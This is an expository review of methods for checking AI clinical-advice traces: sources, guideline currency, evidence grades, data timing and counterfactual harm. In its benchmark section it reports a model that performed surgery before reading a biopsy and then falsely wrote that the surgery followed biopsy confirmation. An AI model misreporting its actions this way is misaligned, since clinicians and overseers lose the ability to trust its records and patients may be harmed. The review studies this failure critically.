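There is less evidence about the specialized search tools that many doctors use. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 physicians to compare answers without knowing which system had written them. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence to three general-purpose models on source quality and ease of verification. However, in the main analysis they saw the answers without citations, so their ratings don't show whether the sources supported the claims. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, although independent researchers analyzed the results.

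Lotan and colleagues checked whether OpenEvidence's sources existed, but not whether they supported its claims. Paije Wilson and four colleagues examined how the tool summarizes its sources and found inaccuracies, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a post on a health librarians' blog. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reviewed 157 studies of health models that retrieve information and found that 116 reported no check of whether the evidence supported the answer.

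Software could do some of this checking for clinicians if it has access to the sources. Ahmed and colleagues asked three language models to rate how verifiable answers were on a five-point scale. Answers with no usable citations scored 4.3, almost the same as answers with real ones. When the models also received a report on which citations existed and were relevant, the score for answers with no usable citations fell to 1.4. Zhang and colleagues' automated judge was given both the claim and the quotation, and it agreed closely with two human reviewers.

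### Is the source current?

A publication date is easy to check, but it doesn't show whether a newer version has replaced the document. A clinician can't rely on a language model to detect this either. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about changes between guideline versions. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and an outdated one 15% of the time, though newer models may do better.

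Guan and colleagues found that models' accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines, even those published before the training data end, rather than dropping suddenly at that date. They suggest that older guidelines appear more often in the training data because more people have cited them. Giving models search tools changed accuracy by between −3% and +14%.

The models were only 25% to 54% as accurate at recalling earlier versions of the guidance as they were at recalling the current version. Auditors need the earlier versions because they have to judge advice by the guidance in force when the system gave it. Alu and Oluwadare propose logging every update to the system's library, so an auditor can see what the library contained on a given day without asking a model.

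Some systems favor recent papers, but a paper's age is only a rough guide to whether its evidence is current. SCEPTER, which Bâra and Oprea (2026) describe in *Too much evidence, too little time*, searches PubMed for evidence about a patient's case and raises the relevance score of any paper from the last five years by 15%. In the walking example, a small new cohort study would get this increase, but the 2014 meta-analysis of randomized step-counter trials would not, even though it is better evidence on whether step counters improve blood glucose.

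### Does it apply to this patient?

A source can be real, accurate and current but concern a different situation. The cohort study in the walking example differs from the advice in three ways:

- **Population:** the study followed people without dysglycemia, unlike this patient.
- **Exposure:** it compared people who walked different amounts, but the advice is to start walking more.
- **Outcome:** it measured the odds of developing dysglycemia over five years, while the system's estimate is about average glucose next week.

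A clinician can find all three differences in the study's abstract if the trace links to it. A checker like the one Jin and colleagues built would not flag them, because it compares a claim with a paper without using information about the patient.

The clinician's location may also matter. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence for ten common conditions and stated where they worked. They rated answers to searches from the United States as closer to management guidelines than answers to searches from elsewhere. The study was small and exploratory, but it suggests that clinicians outside the United States should check whether a cited guideline applies where they practice.

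Alu and Oluwadare's design would address part of this problem by flagging studies whose participants don't represent the wider population and showing the clinician a warning next to the recommendation. The clinician would still need to check the patient's own circumstances separately. For example, a patient with a foot ulcer may need different advice about walking even if the study included plenty of people of the same age, sex and ethnicity.

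If the system doesn't mention foot ulcers, a clinician won't discover the omission by checking its citations. Such omissions are common. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, AI Overviews received 22% of the available points for completeness, and even on accuracy, 89% of the points they lost were for missing content.

### What a grade of evidence can convey

Since few clinicians have time to read every source, some systems attach a grade to each claim. Ahmed and colleagues built one called HEG-TKG, which answers questions about six neuromuscular diseases from a database of linked facts. Each fact has the PubMed number of a paper and one of three grades:

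- **Gold:** a curated reference work contains the fact, and the system also found it separately in the research literature.
- **Silver:** the fact came from more than one document or more than one language model.
- **Bronze:** one language model extracted the fact from one source.

In testing, 2% of the facts HEG-TKG retrieved were gold, 9% were silver and 89% were bronze. Three neurologists rated its answers 0.7 to 1.7 points higher for verifiability on a five-point scale than answers from a model without retrieval.

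The grades measure agreement between sources, which is only part of what makes evidence strong. Ahmed and colleagues still translate gold, silver and bronze into "high", "moderate" and "low" on GRADE, a scale guideline panels use to rate their certainty about an effect. A GRADE panel also considers study design, the precision of the results and how closely they match the question.

The difference could reverse the ranking in the walking example. Several cohort studies might find that people who walk more have lower glucose, so the claim would get a silver grade. But they could all be confounded in the same way, since healthier people tend to walk more. The pooled analysis of step-counter trials is a single paper, so its finding of no improvement in HbA1c could get a bronze grade, even though randomization protects against that confounding.

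Agreement between papers also means less when they report on the same patients. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that language models give too much credit to multiple papers from one trial. Its title suggests that this can persist even when a model recognizes that the papers are related. HEG-TKG's silver grade has a further weakness. Under its definition, two language models reading the same paper could be enough to earn it.

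A grade also doesn't guarantee that the cited paper contains the claim. Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare 200 of HEG-TKG's claims with the abstracts of the cited papers. The abstracts directly supported 53% of the claims and contradicted 1%. For the other 46%, the abstract was on the right topic but didn't state the claim. Ahmed and colleagues report this as 99% agreement, counting every claim that the abstract didn't contradict.

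SCEPTER takes more account of study design. It gives more weight to claims from stronger types of study and reports contradictions between papers. But it also calculates an "evidence support score" for each hypothesis, which depends only on the number of relevant papers:

*E* = 1 − 1 / (1 + (*N* + 1.5*R*)/10)

*N* is the number of papers, and *R* is the number published in the last five years. With 20 papers, 10 of them recent, the score is 0.78. The score would be the same if all 20 had found that walking made no difference. It shows how much researchers have studied a question, but a clinician could easily mistake it for a measure of how strongly the evidence favors the hypothesis.

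Alu and Oluwadare propose storing a GRADE rating with each source, which would avoid some of these problems. From the rating, a clinician can see how certain experts are about an average effect in the people studied, but not whether the effect is large enough to matter, whether it applies to this patient, or whether the system has described it correctly. Low certainty alone is no reason to reject low-risk advice, such as telling most patients to walk a little more.

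### Associations learned from a cohort

An example from pneumonia care shows how useful it can be to inspect the numbers in a fitted model, such as PerCaM-Health's edge weights or the hazard ratios in Google's health-age score.

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but nobody could interpret its workings. A simpler model trained on the same data produced readable rules, including one that said asthma lowered the risk of death. Doctors recognized that this pattern arose because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. The researchers decided against using the neural network, since it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others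 that nobody had noticed.

Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using a model that shows how each variable raises or lowers the predicted risk. Asthma again appeared protective, but because the model was readable, an expert could find that effect and remove or correct it.

The model's result was accurate for the data, since patients with asthma did die less often under the care they received. But it would have been dangerous to use that result to decide who should receive less care.

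The doctors caught the error because the model showed the direction of the effect, which they knew was backwards. They also knew how hospitals treated these patients, which explained the result. PerCaM-Health's edge list would have hidden the problem because its weights show only strength, and a strong edge from asthma to death would look reasonable to a doctor.

Errors that match expectations are much harder to catch. If healthier people walk more, a model may exaggerate the benefit of walking, but the direction will look right, so a clinician will have little reason to question it. Few clinicians could say from experience whether 1,000 extra steps should lower glucose by 1 or 3 mg/dL.

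Related variables can also hide an error. Suppose the pneumonia data had included prescriptions for asthma inhalers. The model might have attributed most of the apparent protection to the inhalers and little to asthma itself. A doctor would then have seen nothing strange, because it makes sense that treatment would help.

### A group of similar patients

Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, proposes that models trained on health records should show clinicians a group of similar patients and what happened to them, instead of only a risk score. Zheng argues that this is closer to how doctors reason, because they often compare a new patient with earlier ones. It would also give them more to check, since they could count the patients in the group, compare outcomes under different treatments and remove anyone who didn't belong. Nobody has yet tested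 whether this improves decisions.

To find these groups, the model learns to place patients from the same clinical group close together. Training also includes "near misses", patients who look similar but belong to a different group, so it learns which differences matter. Zheng's design checks the records for errors and bias before training and later uses clinicians' feedback to refine the groups.

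The result depends heavily on which patients count as similar. In Zheng's example of a 75-year-old who takes diuretics, the best comparison group for predicting kidney injury may differ from the best group for predicting heart failure. Many current models use a single measure of similarity for every question, combining everything from age to laboratory results.

A stricter definition of similarity makes the group more like the patient but also smaller, so the result is less precise. For example, a system might find 400 people with about the same age and glucose as the patient with the step counter, all of whom started walking more. A year later, 60% have lower glucose, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the system also requires the same medication, only 40 people remain and the figure is 45%, with a margin of about 15 points. A clinician who sees only one of these groups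 can't tell how much the result depends on the definition of similarity.

Gaps in the records also affect who appears in the group. Zheng points out that a laboratory test may be missing because a doctor thought it unnecessary, and that some diagnoses are in the record only because billing required them. In the walking example, the system could compare the patient only with people who had recorded step counts, and they may be healthier or more motivated than average. People who gave up walking because of foot pain may also have stopped wearing the device. If the system dropped them for missing data, walking would look more successful than it was.

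A peer group can also reproduce the asthma error. For a patient with pneumonia and asthma, the system might show 50 similar patients, nearly all of whom survived. Every record could be correct, and the clinician might still conclude that the patient was safe to send home. To see the problem, the clinician would need to know how many of those 50 had received intensive care.

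## What can a clinician check in the patient's own data over time?

The patient's own readings are the easiest part of a trace for a clinician to question, because the patient is usually there to ask. Only the patient can say whether they wore the watch all day, felt ill last week or skipped their tablets. But the clinician has to know which readings to ask about, and that depends on how much the trace shows about each one.

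### Where did the readings come from?

*Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority* (Xie, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a patient with hypertension who brings an AI summary to an appointment. The summary includes the conclusion that "blood pressure control has worsened" and a recommendation for stronger treatment. The conclusion could be based on readings from a validated home monitor, a watch's estimates, numbers the patient typed in, or a trend inferred from incomplete data. If the readings are recent, consistently high and in line with the clinical record, they can inform the discussion. If their source is unclear, the clinician should confirm the finding with a standard assessment before acting on it.

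Xie and colleagues want developers to disclose the model and its version, the data sources, the dates and time window of the key readings, and which values the system measured and which it inferred. They expect many consumer products to fall short of this for now. For the walking advice, the second line of the trace could include:

- **Steps:** watch, measured on 14 of 14 days; days 6 to 8 far below this patient's usual range
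- **Glucose:** skin sensor, measured on 14 of 14 days; a six-hour gap on day 9 left empty

The note about days 6 to 8 gives the clinician a reason to ask what happened, and the patient can then mention the cold.

*AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes software that produces this kind of information for language models. If a watch and a phone both report steps on the same day, the software uses one count and never adds the two together. It also marks days with too few hours of data, leaves gaps empty, and compares a reading with the patient's baseline only if there are at least 14 valid days of data from the same device.

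They tested it with nine models on data from ten simulated people. One had walked 7,409 steps, but their phone and watch had recorded many of the same steps. When gpt-oss-120b read the raw data, it added the two counts and answered 11,405. That error is about four times the change in the walking advice.

A model's answer can omit a warning that was in the data. For a person with three days missing from a week, the software counted 29,680 steps over four days and marked the true total as unknown. Llama 3.3 70B still gave 29,680 as the total for the week. Such mistakes were rare in the strongest models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 answered at least 96% of the questions correctly from raw data and all of them with the software. Kodathala and colleagues work at the company that developed the software.

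Inferred values are harder to spot because they make a record look complete. In *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026), conventional software gave heart rate and blood oxygen for only 70% of recordings, partly because it rejected poor signals. GPT-4o mini gave values for all of them. Its average heart rate error was also smaller (12 beats per minute, compared with 22), so inferred values can be useful. But a clinician who sees an unbroken series can't tell which values came from signals the conventional software would have rejected. Khatibi and colleagues' system fills gaps with earlier or later readings, which creates the same problem if the filled values aren't marked.

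### When did each result become available?

For hospital records, the trace also needs to show when data became available. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that converts such records into standard research formats and stores when each event happened separately from when it became available. The software also links every event to its row in the original file, so an auditor can retrieve that row with one command. If several rows describe the same event, the software merges them but keeps all the links. If those rows disagree, it follows a rule the developers set in advance, and it treats a conflict with no rule as an error.

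For a decision at time *τ*, the software includes an event only if it had both happened and become available by then:

*t*(event) ≤ *τ* and *t*(available) ≤ *τ*

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a patient from MIMIC-IV, a research database of real hospital records. The decision came 44.08 hours after admission.

| Event | Hour it happened | Hour it became available | Could it inform the decision? |
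|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse gives ceftriaxone, an antibiotic | 4.37 | 4.38 | Yes |
| Doctor orders vitamin D | 12.32 | 12.32 (assumed) | Yes |
| Thyroid test | 40.10 | 48.07 | No |
| Vitamin B12 test | 40.10 | 48.07 | No |

Staff took the blood for the thyroid test four hours before the decision, but the result arrived four hours after it. An auditor who saw only the collection time might blame the clinician for ignoring a result that nobody had yet.

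This approach is weaker when the source gives no availability time, as with the vitamin D order. The software assumed that the order was available immediately and flagged the assumption. It made the same assumption for 11% of timed events in MIMIC-IV, 51% in a Johns Hopkins data set and 99.8% in a University of Colorado data set. For the Colorado data, checking availability is therefore almost the same as checking when events happened. Even a recorded availability time shows only when a result entered the system, and the clinician may have read it much later or not at all.

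The software also doesn't track changes to individual fields, so a decision can be based on information recorded after it. The same patient's record includes a laxative that the pharmacy dispensed at hour 12, with the status "Discontinued via patient discharge". The software treats this entry as available at hour 44, but the patient stayed 75 hours, so the status probably dates from the end of the stay. Giving a model this entry at hour 44 would reveal that the patient was going to be well enough to leave.

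### Did the patient get the drug?

A hospital can record the same drug when a doctor orders it, again when the pharmacy dispenses it and again when a nurse gives it. Yang and colleagues keep these records separate because the process can stop at any stage. One patient in their example had an order for a flu vaccine, but the dispensing record was marked "Discontinued". The same patient had an administration record for a saline flush marked "Not Flushed", so even a record from the last stage doesn't prove that a patient received the treatment.

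Yang and colleagues found that an earlier published conversion of MIMIC-IV records used a single type for all drug entries, so a clinician working from that version couldn't tell an order from a dose.

There is usually no administration record for a patient at home. Suppose the patient with the step counter was prescribed metformin, a common diabetes drug, but never collected it. A trace that lists metformin as a current treatment would make it look as if the drug isn't working, and the system might recommend a second one. The clinician can avoid this mistake by checking whether the trace shows a prescription or a collected supply, and asking the patient whether they take the drug.

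### What happens when the times are wrong?

Yang and colleagues tested their software's 55 automatic checks by planting 28 faults that simple checks of format and row counts would miss. The full set caught all 28. Without the 21 checks that compare different stages of the conversion or use reference information, the software caught only 13. The result is encouraging, but the developers chose both the faults and the checks, and they say tests on independently collected errors should come next. The checks also can't show that the original record was right, so if a nurse typed the wrong dose, the software would preserve the error.

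A second experiment measured how much incorrect timestamps can distort a model's apparent accuracy. It used 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients who stayed in hospital for at least three days. Six hours after admission, a model predicted which patients would die before discharge or within a day after it. Of all the patients, 3.2% did.

Yang and colleagues trained one version on only the information available at that time. For another version, they dated all of the stay's diagnoses to admission. This misdating can happen by accident, because some hospital tables list the diagnoses for a stay without including when doctors made them.

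The results are measured in AUROC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Times in the training data | Times in the test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.829 |
| Backdated | Backdated | 0.965 |
| Backdated | Correct | 0.642 |

The 0.965 is inflated because the model's data at hour six included complications that doctors diagnosed only days later. Those diagnoses wouldn't exist yet in a real hospital, so the realistic figure for this model is 0.642. A hospital that compared 0.965 with the other model's 0.829 would buy the worse model, because the scores alone don't show that one is inflated.

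Delays like the one for the thyroid test had much less effect on average accuracy in this experiment. A version that ignored when data became available and used only the time of each event scored within 0.012 of the correctly trained one on the same realistic test. But such delays can still determine whether a particular piece of advice was reasonable when the system gave it.

### Two weeks of steps and glucose

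Even if every reading is correct and has the right time, a pattern in one patient's data is weak evidence of cause. Suppose the 14 days behind the walking advice looked like this:

| Days | Number of days | Average steps | Average glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More active | 7 | 8,300 | 150 |
| Less active, well | 4 | 6,500 | 150 |
| Less active, with a cold | 3 | 2,500 | 171 |

Glucose averaged 159 mg/dL on the seven less active days, 9 mg/dL more than on the active days. The two groups differ by about 3,500 steps, so the difference in glucose is 2.6 mg/dL per 1,000 steps, close to the 3 mg/dL in the third line of the trace. But without the three days of illness, both groups average 150 mg/dL, so this match doesn't confirm the trace's figure.

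Eleven days are too few to tell whether walking affects this patient. If the patient's daily average has a standard deviation of about 12 mg/dL, the observed difference of zero has a margin of error of about 17 mg/dL in either direction. Reducing the margin to 3 mg/dL would take about 123 active days and 123 quiet days, or eight months of data. It would take longer if high days tend to follow high days, as they often do. But the patient's weight, medication and diet could all change over eight months.

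Another trap is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the usual level. If *r* is the correlation between one week's average and the next, the expected value is:

next week = usual level + *r* × (this week − usual level)

If the patient usually averages 150 mg/dL, has a bad week at 160, and *r* is 0.4, the expected average for the next week is 154. That is a fall of 6 mg/dL without any change in behavior, twice what the system predicted from walking. Since systems tend to issue advice after a bad week, the patient's glucose will often improve afterwards whether or not the advice works.

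People also tend to change several habits at once. A patient who takes the advice seriously might start walking more, give up sugary drinks and go to bed earlier, all on the same day. If their glucose then falls by 9 mg/dL, walking could explain all of the drop or none of it, and no calculation can separate the effects of habits that always change together. An N-of-1 trial would avoid this by changing only the walking.

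Language models often explain a patient's data without accounting for these difficulties. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, gave three small models data from college students' phones and wearables and asked them to explain days with unusually low activity, sleep or mood. Most explanations described the unusual day correctly, but many also attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without support in the data. Another model graded all 14,922 explanations, and unsupported causes were the most common kind of overreach it found.

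Giving the models more data didn't reliably reduce overreach. In one of the three data sets, adding phone use, class schedules and deadlines left the rate unchanged, perhaps because a deadline makes stress seem a more plausible explanation. Instructions to stay within the evidence reduced overreach by about 40% on average. Larger models may do better. Zhu and colleagues also point out that cautious wording isn't enough, since "may suggest stress" is still unsupported if nothing in the data concerns stress. A clinician can check this quickly by looking for a measurement of the cause given in the explanation.

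### Does predicting glucose mean causing it?

PerCaM-Health's cohort graph follows the idea of Granger causality. The standard test for it compares two ways of predicting today's glucose, *G*(*t*). The first uses only yesterday's glucose, and the second adds yesterday's steps, *S*(*t* − 1):

*G*(*t*) = *a* + *bG*(*t* − 1) + error

*G*(*t*) = *a* + *bG*(*t* − 1) + *cS*(*t* − 1) + error

If the second equation predicts clearly better, steps "Granger-cause" glucose. As a guide to causes, the test can be wrong in both directions.

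A patient's data can show a link between walking and glucose even when walking has no effect on glucose. Suppose a cold made the patient tired a day before it raised their glucose. A low step count would then predict high glucose the next day, even after accounting for earlier glucose readings. The link would be real and could serve as an early warning of illness, but a longer walk on the first day wouldn't have prevented the rise.

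A test on daily data can also miss a real effect. If a walk lowers glucose for only a few hours, yesterday's steps may not predict today's average glucose, and the test would find no link even though walking works. A test on readings taken every few minutes might find the link. The test's time step is therefore worth showing in the trace.

Comparing steps and glucose on the same day has the opposite problem, because glucose can affect walking. A patient who sees a high reading may go for a walk to bring it down. Days with high glucose would then have more steps, and walking could look harmful even if every walk lowered glucose. The clinician can ask whether the patient walks in response to the readings, which may not be clear from the data alone.

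### Does the evidence reach the advice?

A trace can contain the right evidence while the advice ignores it. In *Seeing Is Not Acting*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with WARD, a benchmark of 240 clinical decision points drawn from the records of 40 patients across 95 hospital stays. At each point, a language model received everything available by then and nothing later. It had to pick out the relevant evidence, describe the patient's current state and propose the next actions. GPT-4o drafted the reference answers, and 20 physicians reviewed and corrected them.

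Scores are F1, as for PerCaM-Health's graphs, but shown as percentages. The physicians' scores come from three doctors who answered 50 of the 240 decision points. The last column shows the average of nine models on the same 50.

| Task | Median of 12 models, all points | Physicians, 50 points | Models, same 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking out evidence | 48% | Not reported | Not reported |
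| Describing the patient's state | 18% | 28% | 15% |
| Choosing the next actions | 12% | 35% | 16% |

The models were much better at finding evidence than at using it, but part of the gap comes from the scoring. To get credit for evidence, a model only had to choose the right items from the record and label their role. For states and actions, its wording had to match the full meaning of a reference answer, and even the physicians scored only 35% on actions. The fairest comparison is in the last two columns, where the physicians scored about twice as high as the models on both tasks.

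Ding and colleagues also found that when a model had picked out at least one piece of evidence for a finding or critical action, it still missed or contradicted that finding or action 74% to 91% of the time.

In one of these cases, a woman had undergone thyroid surgery, and her record contained two reports on cell samples, one showing cancer and the other showing none. Qwen3-14B summarized both reports correctly, but then listed both results as pending and recommended further investigation before the surgery she had already had. A clinician who checked only whether the model had found the reports would have missed the error.

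In a second test, four models managed ten simulated cases by issuing one instruction at a time. Only 11% of their actions moved a case forward along the recorded course of care, although another 53% were clinically valid steps with no result in the record. In one case, GPT-5.6 Terra performed cancer surgery before reading the biopsy report. It later wrote that the surgery had followed confirmation from the biopsy, but its action log showed that the surgery came first. The benchmark did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

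The walking advice could fail in the same way. The system might recommend 1,000 more steps a day even though the trace cites last week's clinic note about a foot ulcer, with the correct date and a working link. To catch this, the clinician has to read the note and judge whether the advice suits someone with an ulcer.

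## What does a counterfactual estimate tell a clinician?

A clinician can check a citation against the original study and can ask the patient about an odd reading, but neither method can check the last line of the walking trace. That line estimates that 1,000 more steps a day would lower the patient's average glucose next week by 3 mg/dL. The estimate compares next week's average glucose with and without the extra steps, and the clinician can observe only one of the two.

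### The outcome that nobody sees

Researchers call the patient's glucose in each version a potential outcome. If the patient walks more and averages 152 mg/dL, nobody will know what the average would have been without the extra steps. Going back to the old routine a week later wouldn't reveal it, because meals, sleep and illnesses would be different that week.

A model has to estimate the missing outcome from other data, usually data on other people who walked a different amount. The estimate is valid only under three assumptions.

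| Assumption | What it means | How it could fail for the walking advice |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The outcome we see after a treatment is the one the model means by that treatment | "1,000 more steps" could be a brisk walk after dinner or pacing during phone calls, with different effects on glucose |
| No unmeasured confounding | Among people who look alike in the data, those who walked more and those who walked less would have had the same average glucose if they had walked the same amount | Some of those who walked less were ill, and the data don't record illness |
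| Overlap | Every kind of patient had some chance of walking more and some chance of walking less | Hardly anyone with a foot ulcer walks more, so the model has to guess from people with healthy feet |

A clinician can check overlap if the trace gives the number of similar people at each level of walking, and consistency if it defines the extra steps. Confounding is harder to check. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) calls the assumption that there is none untestable, although it holds in a randomized trial because treatment is assigned by chance.

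Even if all three assumptions hold, the estimate is an average over patients who share this patient's recorded characteristics. If walking lowers glucose by 8 mg/dL in half of those patients and raises it by 2 mg/dL in the other half, the trace would show the average effect, "3 mg/dL lower", for all of them, even though none of them would experience that effect.

### How many patients would be worse off?

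A large randomized trial would not settle how many patients a treatment harms. Suppose half of the patients on treatment A have a bad outcome, and so do half of those on treatment B. The treatments look equivalent, but a clinician might want to know *h*, the number of patients in every 100 who are harmed by A, meaning that they would do badly on A and well on B.

| | Bad outcome on B | Good outcome on B | Total |
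|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad outcome on A** | 50 − *h* | *h* | 50 |
| **Good outcome on A** | *h* | 50 − *h* | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The trial provides only the totals. If the same 50 patients do badly on either treatment, *h* is 0 and the choice affects no one. If the patients who do badly on A are exactly those who would do well on B, *h* is 50 and the choice decides every patient's outcome. Any value from 0 to 50 fits the trial equally well. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that a trial shows the spread of outcomes under each treatment but not how each patient would have done on the other treatment.

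If *m*(A) and *m*(B) are the shares of patients who do badly on each treatment, the totals allow this range:

max(0, *m*(A) − *m*(B)) ≤ harmed share ≤ min(*m*(A), 1 − *m*(B))

Suppose glucose gets worse over a month in 30% of patients told to walk more and in 40% of those told to carry on as before. The advice to walk more helps on average, but it could harm anywhere from 0% to 30% of patients. The share who benefit is always 10 percentage points larger than the share harmed, so it lies between 10% and 40%.

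Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range. In the example of treatments A and B, suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. In one group, 90% do badly on A and 10% on B, and in the other these figures are reversed. Half of all patients still do badly on each treatment, but applying the formula to each group separately gives a harmed share between 40% and 50% overall. The clinician also now knows which treatment to give each patient. The range generally narrows to a single number only when the recorded characteristics perfectly predict the outcome on at least one treatment, according to *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*.

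### Simulators that agree on every prediction

Some systems make counterfactual estimates with a patient world model, a simulator that predicts how a patient's health will develop under each treatment. Developers often validate these simulators by comparing their predictions with data or with another simulator's predictions. Qi and Xiong (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Harms*, show that two simulators can pass this test and still give different estimates of how many patients a treatment harms.

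In their example, treatment A or B leads to one of three intermediate health states, each with a probability of one third. Everyone then gets the same care, and in each state half of the patients have a bad outcome. Here are two simulators that fit this description:

- **Nobody harmed:** half of the patients do badly in every state, and the other half do well in every state. Choosing A or B may change a patient's state but never the outcome.
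- **One third harmed:** every patient does badly in one or two of the three states, and the six possible combinations are equally common. A patient who would reach state 1 on A would reach state 2 on B, and likewise 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 1. Take a patient who would reach state 1 on A. Treatment A harms that patient if they do badly in state 1 and well in state 2, which is true of two of the six combinations.

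Both simulators predict the same chance of each state and the same risk within it. More data from real patients couldn't distinguish them, because each patient gets only one treatment and reaches only one state.

Under Qi and Xiong's assumptions, one third is also the largest share of patients that A could harm in this example, although the two-by-two table allowed one half. There are three states and only two possible outcomes, so every patient must have the same outcome in at least two states. At most two thirds of patients can therefore have different outcomes on A and B. Since the totals are equal, A harms half of those patients and B harms the other half.

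This limit depends on two assumptions. A patient's response to the first treatment must be unrelated to their response to later care, which would fail if frail patients did badly at both stages. The outcome in a given state must also not depend on which treatment led there. Qi and Xiong measure departures from these assumptions with *ρ* and *δ*, which are both 0 if the assumptions hold exactly. In this example, the largest possible harmed share is

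min( 1/2, 1/3 + (*ρ* + *δ*)/2 )

With *ρ* and *δ* both at 0.05, the limit rises from 33% to 38%. Once they add up to one third, the limit is back at 50%, and knowing about the intermediate states no longer helps. Observational data generally can't determine either number, so Qi and Xiong recommend stating a range for each and reporting how the answer changes.

They also looked for these problems in two public simulators and reported null results. In EpiCare, which simulates patients over repeated visits, they ran 120 configurations with about a million patients each. Lasting differences between patients created almost no dependence between the stages. The largest value was below 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and every configuration's data were compatible with zero. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, their method gave no tighter limits than a simpler one that compares states two at a time.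 It did better, by up to 11 percentage points, only in experiments where they had deliberately changed EpiCare's behavior.

The null results suggest that developers may gain little from the new method in simulators like these. The harmed share is still uncertain, since the simpler method also gives only a range. Nobody has measured how much estimates of harm differ between simulators in clinical use.

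A simulator can produce a single estimate of the treatment effect for one patient by using the same random numbers under both treatments. Ferdous and Gani's toolkit does this to find the true effect on a simulated individual, which is correct because the simulator defines the truth. With a real patient, reusing the random numbers means assuming which outcome under one treatment goes with which outcome under the other.

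### Does the harmed share matter for the decision?

Sawant and Stensrud (2025) argue in *Counterfactual Harm* that clinicians should not choose treatments by counting the patients who would be worse off. They give a hypothetical example with three options for latent tuberculosis, an infection that isn't yet causing illness. They rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

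| Option | Results | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Suppose a doctor changes treatment whenever the new one would help at least as many patients as it harms. Strong antibiotics would help between half and two thirds of untreated patients, so the doctor adopts them. Weak antibiotics would help between half and two thirds of patients on strong ones, so the doctor changes again. But between two thirds and five sixths of patients are worse off on weak antibiotics than with no treatment, so the same rule would have rejected a direct change from no treatment to weak antibiotics.

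Counting patients ignores how much better or worse off each one is. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to give every outcome a value and compare the averages, which can't produce a cycle like this one. A randomized trial provides everything this method needs except the values. With the ranks as values, the three options tie, but a doctor who gave more weight to avoiding death would prefer either antibiotic to no treatment.

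This is a good argument about choosing a treatment. If nothing in the record distinguishes the patients whom walking would harm from those it would help, the clinician has to give them all the same advice, and the average effect is the right guide. The share of patients harmed is more useful after the treatment is chosen. If up to 30% of patients might be worse off, the clinician has a reason to recheck the patient's glucose in a month, and researchers have a reason to look for a characteristic that predicts who responds badly.

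### Google's health age

Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, provide a test case with real data. They built a score called Coachable Health Age, a simulator that projects the score under different habits, and a language model that turns the projections into a 12-week coaching plan.

The score starts from a person's actual age and adds or subtracts years for resting heart rate, daily steps, sleep and weekly active minutes. (Active minutes are a Fitbit measure of moderate and vigorous activity, in which vigorous minutes count double.) Published studies supply a hazard ratio for each measure, which compares the rate of disease at the person's level with the rate at a reference level. The formula is

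health age = actual age + (1/0.1) × sum of [ *w* × log(hazard ratio) ]

Dividing by 0.1 means that roughly every 10% increase in risk counts as one year. The weight *w* is below 1 because the measures overlap. For instance, people who walk more usually also have more active minutes, so adding both benefits in full would count some of the benefit twice.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the score with a hypothetical 29-year-old:

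| Measure | Value | Hazard ratio | Weight | Years added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily steps | 9,000 | 0.88 | 0.477 | −0.61 |
| Active minutes per week | 420 | 0.71 | 0.695 | −2.39 |
| Resting heart rate | 60 | 1.00 | 0.707 | 0 |
| Sleep | 7 hours | 1.00 | 0.879 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **−3.00** |

This person's health age is therefore about 26. The table is an excellent trace because a clinician can see what each habit contributes, look up the studies and repeat the sum on a calculator. But the studies are observational. The ratio for steps comes from comparing rates of new diabetes among people who walked different amounts, so it is confounded in the same way as the cohort study in the walking trace.

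Lee and colleagues tested whether the score predicts disease by following 18,423 people in All of Us, a US research program, who had no diagnosis of high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes or cardiovascular disease. After eight years, 82.4% of those whose health age was no higher than their actual age were still free of all three, compared with 79.3% of those whose health age was higher. The test isn't fully independent, because the hazard ratio for steps came from an earlier study of All of Us participants.

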